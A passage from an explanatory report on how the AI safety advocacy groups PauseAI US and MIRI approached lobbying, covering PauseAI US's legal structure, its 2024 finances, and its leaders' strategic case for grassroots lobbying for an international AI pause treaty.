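Concern about the law affected how PauseAI US organized itself more than whether it lobbied. The group kept its American work in a separate organization, and in 2024 it hired a director of operations, partly to improve its legal compliance. MIRI's small lobbying total was probably not due to ignorance of the rules, because MIRI had already made the election that most charities overlook. Some of its staff or directors may still have been cautious about lobbying, but that would not appear on a tax return.

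A shortage of money can lead a group to use volunteers, because training them to visit Congress costs much less than hiring a team of lobbyists. PauseAI US ended 2024 with $39,224 in net assets, enough for less than two months at that year's rate of spending. It paid nothing to outside lobbying firms and spent $1,591 on travel. But even a lobby day needs someone to arrange the meetings, and the group still had to find money for De Simone's salary.

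By its own account, PauseAI US chose to lobby mainly for strategic reasons. During the 2024 appeal, a potential donor pointed out that other AI safety groups were already talking to policymakers and asked what its lobbying would add. De Simone answered that most of them focused on domestic regulation, while PauseAI US would argue for an international treaty. He also said that many offices had never heard of the danger of losing control of AI until he raised it.

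Elmore answered that PauseAI US draws its authority from grassroots support, while other groups rely on prestige or expensive lobbying. She thought its blunt demand for a pause would also make more moderate groups' requests seem reasonable. That plan requires constituents to attend meetings with lawmakers, whether the organization is a charity or a 501(c)(4).
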